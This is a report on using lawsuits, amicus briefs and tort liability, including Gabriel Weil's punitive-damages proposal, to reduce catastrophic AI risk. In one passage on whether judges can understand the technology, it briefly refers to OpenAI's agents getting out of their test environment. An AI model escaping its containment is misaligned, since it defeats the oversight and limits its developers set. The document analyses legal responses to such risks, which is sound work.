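People have entered the field by different routes. Whitmer spent his career in commercial litigation, Rashkovich worked for a regulator, and Calvin joined Encode two years after leaving law school. Trial experience is especially useful to a group considering its own lawsuit, because someone has to question witnesses and handle discovery. Computer scientists and biologists can contribute without changing jobs, by checking the technical claims in a brief, signing it or testifying.

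Probably fewer than twenty lawyers in the United States work full time on litigation over catastrophic AI risk. This is a rough estimate based on the size of the groups: LASST was hiring one lawyer in January 2026, and Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025, not all of them lawyers. Other lawyers at private firms, universities and consumer groups spend part of their time on these cases.

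## Is impact litigation suited to reducing catastrophic risk?

Lawyers who worry about human extinction were debating how to use the law against it before most of the AI cases were filed. The law professor Bliss (2024) studied them in *Existential Advocacy*, through 53 interviews and fieldwork at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group. These lawyers considered a range of possible goals and strategies and used formal procedures to pick the ones likely to have the most impact, whereas most public-interest lawyers start with a client or a community. They saw suing an AI lab to prevent a risky release as one promising option among many.

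### Who sues over an extinction?

Courts mostly compensate people for harm that has already happened. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and after a smaller disaster the company responsible might not have enough money to pay the victims. Preventing extinction would mostly benefit future generations, who can't sue and, as one of Bliss's interviewees said, "don't get to chime in."

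Some countries give future generations legal protection. Bliss cites research that found references to them in 81 national constitutions. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court relied partly on a duty to them when it ruled against the national climate law. The preamble to the US Constitution mentions "posterity", but American courts don't treat the preamble as a source of rights, and the young plaintiffs in *Juliana* lost.

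Bliss also asks how lawyers can be accountable to people who can't instruct them. A living client can reject a settlement or dismiss the lawyer. The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 avoid the legal side of this problem by claiming their own losses, but future people still can't tell them they have asked for the wrong thing.

The usual reply is that a court can act before the harm occurs, as the November plaintiffs want. The objection is decisive against a claim for damages over extinction itself, but it is much weaker when a smaller accident has the same cause as the feared disaster, because that accident has victims who can sue. Lawyers have had such accidents to work with since the Hugging Face break-in.

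### How far does AI advance during a lawsuit?

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that courts are too slow. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in 2023. By May 2026 the docket had more than 1,300 entries, and the trial court still seemed far from a decision. In the first months of 2026 the case moved from docket entry 1,082 to 1,266, while Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

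Researchers often track AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In 2026 Anthropic and the forecasting group AI Futures both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. Musk's case took 21.4 months from the federal complaint to the verdict. At that rate, task length would double about 5.3 times during the case, growing about 41-fold. If the best model could do half-hour tasks when Musk sued, the best model at the time of the verdict could do tasks of about 20 hours.

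The table applies the same calculation to some faster proceedings.

| Proceeding | Dates | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge pauses Colorado's AI law after xAI sues | 9–27 April 2026 | 0.6 | 1.1 times |
| Judge refuses xAI an injunction in California | 29 December 2025 – 4 March 2026 | 2.1 | 1.4 times |
| Delaware reviews OpenAI's restructuring | 9 October 2024 – 28 October 2025 | 12.6 | 9 times |
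| Musk's federal case reaches a verdict | 5 August 2024 – 18 May 2026 | 21.4 | 41 times |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised that to 4.7 months. Over the length of Musk's case, task length would grow about 6 times at the first rate and 23 times at the second. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more danger, however.

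The main reply to Wilf-Townsend is that injunctions and settlements come sooner than verdicts. The first two rows of the table support this, but in both cases a company was asking a judge to stop a state from enforcing a law. Asking a judge to halt a company's main business is a much bigger request, and judges are likely to want more evidence before granting it. Early orders can also be short-lived. Amazon won its injunction against Perplexity about four months after suing, and an appeals court overturned it five months later.

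The time it takes to reach a settlement varies more. The attorneys general settled with OpenAI in about a year. But a large group of states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users, and the settlement, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls a landmark, came nearly three years later, in August 2026.

A settlement can also compensate plaintiffs without making AI any safer. People who want a global moratorium on advanced AI have pointed out that artists might settle for royalties, and workers who lose their jobs for a share of the profits. The November plaintiffs could face a similar choice. One of them, Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants Americans to have "a say and a stake" in AI's future, and a company could offer a stake without slowing its AI development.

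Wilf-Townsend also thinks delay changes who wins. He notes that the combined 2026 AI spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would rank 25th in the world if they were a country's economy. Few judges will put that much at risk over a legal question that could go either way. He points out that the only copyright ruling that has cost an AI company a large sum, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was about pirated books. It led to a $1.5 billion settlement, but the judge didn't hold that training on copyrighted work was itself illegal.

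The potential harm to investors is a serious problem for anyone seeking a freeze. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could value it at about $1.4 trillion, so a judge who rules later will probably have more investors to worry about. The plaintiffs can partly answer this concern because they aren't asking to withdraw existing models, and people could keep using today's chatbots. But a freeze could still hurt investors, who are paying for future models.

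The slowness of litigation is therefore a strong objection to any plan that depends on winning at trial, but it matters less for precedents. A ruling on who is responsible for an AI agent would also apply to later agents, though it would have to come before the damage to help prevent it.

### Can judges understand the technology?

In Tam Hunt's Hawaii suit, OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a matter for Congress and the president. One reason to agree is that legislators can hold hearings and hire technical staff, while a judge mostly depends on what the two sides choose to present.

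Judges can still learn how a particular system works. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court traced where the shopping agent's screenshots went and based its decision on that. A judge could similarly work out how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. Deciding whether the next model will be too dangerous to build is much harder, because experts disagree and nobody can inspect the model yet. The objection is therefore strong against a freeze and fairly weak against a claim about a past incident. A brief from computer scientists can help a judge with either question, but it can't settle a disagreement among experts.

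### What does a loss cost?

A bad precedent could block better cases and new laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that if California lost to xAI, Congress and state legislators would lose "a whole avenue of public transparency".

Advocates' own lawsuits can also lead to harmful precedent. If the nonprofits lost the November suit and appealed, and a California appeals court published an opinion that developing AI can't be a public nuisance, every trial court in the state would have to follow it. That could damage Attorney General Bonta's case against OpenAI, which is in a California trial court and is stronger than the nonprofits' case.

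Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the verdict against Musk in his OpenAI lawsuit to the Battle of Bunker Hill, a defeat in a war the Americans won, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). Defeats have helped some movements, but Molo was talking about an appeal, and Musk's loss set no precedent on charitable trusts that could hurt anyone else.

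Careful advocates can't keep questions about catastrophic AI risk out of court by staying away, because someone will probably always be willing to bring a weak case. Daily Dot's *OpenAI sued for facilitating the eventual creation of autonomous, evil, murder bots* describes a proposed class action from February 2024 in which a Florida woman asked for a pause in AI development. The complaint combined privacy violations, fake pornography and autonomous weapons. Hunt sued on his own the following year. Safety groups therefore need to be ready with briefs that ask judges to rule narrowly, as LASST did in the virus research case. This argument supports filing briefs more than filing a risky suit.

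### Would the work move elsewhere?

An injunction against five companies doesn't bind a sixth company or a laboratory in China. Bliss explains that this limit matters so much for extinction because extinction would affect every country, no matter where the fatal system was built.

The November plaintiffs reduced the problem by suing five leading American developers at once. Even if others caught up, the delay might give researchers time to make AI safer. Nobody knows how long the delay would last, though, and engineers at the five companies could leave for competitors. The problem is worse for the states that have sued only OpenAI, because a strict order could drive its customers to companies that are no more careful.

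The objection that court orders may not bind foreign developers is probably the best reason to doubt that a court-ordered freeze would work. It applies less to rules about liability and disclosure. A foreign company that sells to Californians generally has to follow California law, so a precedent can apply to it even if it was never a defendant.

### What current law can already do

Lawyers don't have to wait for a new statute if an old one applies. Tech Justice Law's premise is that conduct illegal for a person shouldn't become immune because software carried it out. In Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*, Platkin goes further, calling it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are "unsafe in any respect".

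The first claim is a good guide to cases about hacking or wrongful death, but the second overstates the law. Companies can legally sell products they know are dangerous, such as chainsaws, and manufacturers are usually liable only if a product has a defect, lacks a proper warning or poses an unreasonable risk. Platkin may be able to show that a frontier model is unreasonably dangerous, but he can't win just by showing that its maker knew of some danger.

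According to Bernard and Hendrix, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Many of the claims resemble those against Meta. The states can point to injured users, and they are also asking for limits on self-improving models, a remedy aimed at future AI. This is an easier way to get a court to consider catastrophic risk than suing over that risk alone.

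*The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, Politico, 2026) compares AI lawsuits to the campaign against cigarette makers. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, and 46 states reached a joint settlement in 1998 that included limits on advertising. By then the states had decades of medical bills to show the court, so the comparison fits lawsuits over harm to chatbot users much better than lawsuits over a disaster that hasn't happened.

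### What would discovery reveal?

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best evidence that litigation can expose a company's records. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the trial exhibits included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes. In some of the texts, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg discussed trying to buy OpenAI together. OpenAI's suspicions about the two men therefore had some basis, but the texts didn't implicate the nonprofits it had subpoenaed.

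The documents useful for reducing catastrophic risk would be internal estimates of danger, test results and records of who overruled whom before a release. Musk's case produced few of these. A case about the Hugging Face attack should produce more, and Bonta's suit seems the most likely to reach the point of producing them.

The benefit of discovery is limited. Protective orders may keep technical documents from the public, and companies may respond by writing less down, which could discourage safety staff from recording their concerns. Incident reports under laws such as SB 53 arrive sooner, so discovery is more useful for checking whether those reports are true.

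### Weil's proposal: charging for the disaster in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the most developed answer to the complaint that courts act too late. He wants to use tort law, which makes people pay for injuring others, to make AI developers pay for the risks they create before the worst of those risks materialise. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) introduces him as a specialist in climate policy, which also deals with companies that impose costs on everyone else.

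*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's post on his proposal, identifies two gaps in current law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, which is difficult when nobody knows what a careful AI developer would have done. Courts also tightly limit punitive damages, the extra money a defendant pays as punishment or deterrence. Weil would fill the first gap with strict liability, the rule at issue in the virus research case. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI developers to people who keep a pet tiger.

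The second gap matters more for catastrophes. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. A company that can never pay for such a disaster has too little financial reason to prevent it. He would therefore add the expected cost of the uninsurable disaster to the damages for a smaller accident that the company can pay for.

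Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing an accident with $100 million of damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion of damage. Victims of the catastrophe could not collect any compensation. A $20 million testing programme would halve both risks.

| | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 1% | 0.5% |
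| Chance of the catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected loss from the catastrophe | $100 million | $50 million |
| Developer's expected bill under ordinary damages | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Developer's expected bill with Weil's punitive damages | $101 million | $50.5 million |

Under ordinary damages, testing saves the developer only $500,000 in expected liability, so a company that cares only about money won't spend $20 million on it. Under Weil's approach, a court hearing a case about the accident divides the catastrophe's expected loss of $100 million by the accident's 1% chance of happening, then adds the resulting $10 billion to the ordinary $100 million in damages. A 1% chance of owing $10.1 billion gives the developer an expected liability of about $101 million. Testing would reduce that by $50.5 million, which is more than the $20 million it costs.

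The punitive award in this example could be struck down because it is a hundred times the ordinary damages, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times those damages will be constitutional. The Court does allow judges to consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, but it had in mind harm to the plaintiff rather than to all of humanity. For awards under Weil's formula to survive, the Court would probably have to treat deterring mass death as a special case.

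A jury would also have to decide how probable the catastrophe was. If one expert says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in a million, the award would be $100 billion under the first estimate and $1 billion under the second. Discovery could reveal the developer's own estimates, but the jury would still be choosing between guesses.

The discussion of Weil's post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, raised a further criticism. Small accidents serve as warnings, and a company might learn to prevent them without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a $2 million filter might cut the chance of the accident by 90% and leave the catastrophe just as likely. If juries kept awarding $10 billion, the developer's expected damages would fall to about $10 million, and the public would lose its warning.

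Weil accepts that this is a problem. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. An accident that a simple filter could have stopped would lead to little or no punitive damages. That removes most of the reward for hiding warnings, but some accidents would then create no pressure to prevent a catastrophe. The court would have to decide how closely the two risks are connected, which is another difficult technical question.

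A large award could also bankrupt a developer. By February 2026, Weil's proposal included compulsory liability insurance, and the required amount rose with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him. Anthropic's warning about the limits of insurance is less of a problem for Weil than it sounds, because insurers would have to cover the $10 billion award, not the $10 trillion disaster. But they would still need to be able to estimate the risk.

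Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung accept a role for tort law but see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. The disagreement matters less in the United States at present because there is no federal AI regulator to take over.

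Weil says his account of existing law is uncontroversial and his proposals are much more contested, though he says most critics doubt either the catastrophic risk or the political feasibility of his proposals. Judges could extend strict liability to AI without a statute, because judges developed the rule for dangerous activities, but compulsory insurance would need one. Weil has shown in theory how a lawsuit over a small accident could reduce the risk of a large one, but his full formula is far from anything an American court is likely to apply soon.

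### Courts or legislatures?

Money spent on lawsuits could go to lobbying instead. The forum post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that extra effort does more good when it goes into contact with policymakers than into research. It reports that in 2023 the AI industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission on AI as civil society did. The post is about research, but the same reasoning applies to a lawsuit that takes years and is decided on a technicality.

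Hunt wrote in Scientific American that he had spent two years working with state legislators on bills that would have created an AI safety office in Hawaii and required precautions before harm occurred. The bills died early, so he sued. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes similar frustration among advocates and notes that the Trump administration called one bill "unfixable". One of Bliss's interviewees said lawmakers asked how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Judges, unlike lawmakers, can't turn a case away just because something else seems more urgent.

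Congress has passed little, but California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, so the claim that legislatures won't act is only partly true. Wilf-Townsend prefers alternatives to private lawsuits such as agency rules, clear legal limits, independent auditors and faster court procedures. Most of these need legislators to act, and he admits that Congress isn't at its most responsive.

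Lawsuits can also help persuade legislators. The Center for Humane Technology, assessing its own work, says the Character.AI case brought national press coverage and gave the group a chance to speak to the European Commission and a conference for attorneys general. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the November suit strengthens the argument for compulsory safety audits even if it fails, although he finds its extinction claims speculative.

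The choice between litigation and lobbying is less stark because little money is involved. LASST's recommended grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was so small that moving all of it into lobbying would barely change the budget for AI policy, but a suit against five large companies could eventually cost much more.

### Comparing briefs, restructuring challenges and suits for a halt

Advocates using Bliss's "priorities methodology" would want to compare the options on cost, chance of success and size of effect. The cost estimates below are based on salaries and billing rates. The chances and effects are judgements, and a well-informed lawyer could reasonably disagree with any of them.

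| Action | Cost to advocates | Chance of success (judgement) | Effect if it succeeds (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amicus brief on a legal question that will come up again | About $12,500 to $80,000 | Perhaps 1 in 20 that it changes the court's reasoning | Moderate, because a published appeal ruling can affect many laws or companies |
| Petition against a restructuring | Perhaps $50,000 to $300,000 in staff time | Better than even for some concessions, low for everything requested | Moderate, but only for one company |
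| Suit to halt frontier development | At least $1 million, probably much more | Below 1 in 20 for a lasting freeze, perhaps 1 in 6 for narrower limits or a useful settlement | Very large for a freeze that rivals don't undercut, moderate for narrower limits |

The figure for briefs is low because of the research on their influence and because the parties' lawyers usually make the main arguments anyway. But a group could file at least a dozen briefs for the cost of keeping a small legal team on one suit for two years, and an unsuccessful brief rarely does much damage.

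The petitions over OpenAI have the best record so far. The Berkman Klein Center credits letters that LASST's Tyler Whitmer co-wrote with helping to secure "major concessions", and that claim is plausible for some of the details. Musk challenged the same restructuring as a donor, at far greater expense, and got no court order. But few other leading developers began as charities, so there may be few chances to repeat the petitioners' approach.

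The suit for a halt would have the largest effect if it succeeded, but it is the least likely to succeed. Its best chance is probably to win an order about containing AI agents, or to obtain documents that help a state's case. Attorneys general can seek both more easily, so a group with technical expertise might achieve more by helping a state than by suing on its own.

The ranking of legal strategies depends on how soon someone expects a disaster. A brief that improves liability law might take five years to affect how companies behave, so it is worth filing if the danger is decades away. If the danger is two years away, only an emergency order or a quick settlement could arrive in time, and even a small chance of getting one might justify a lawsuit.
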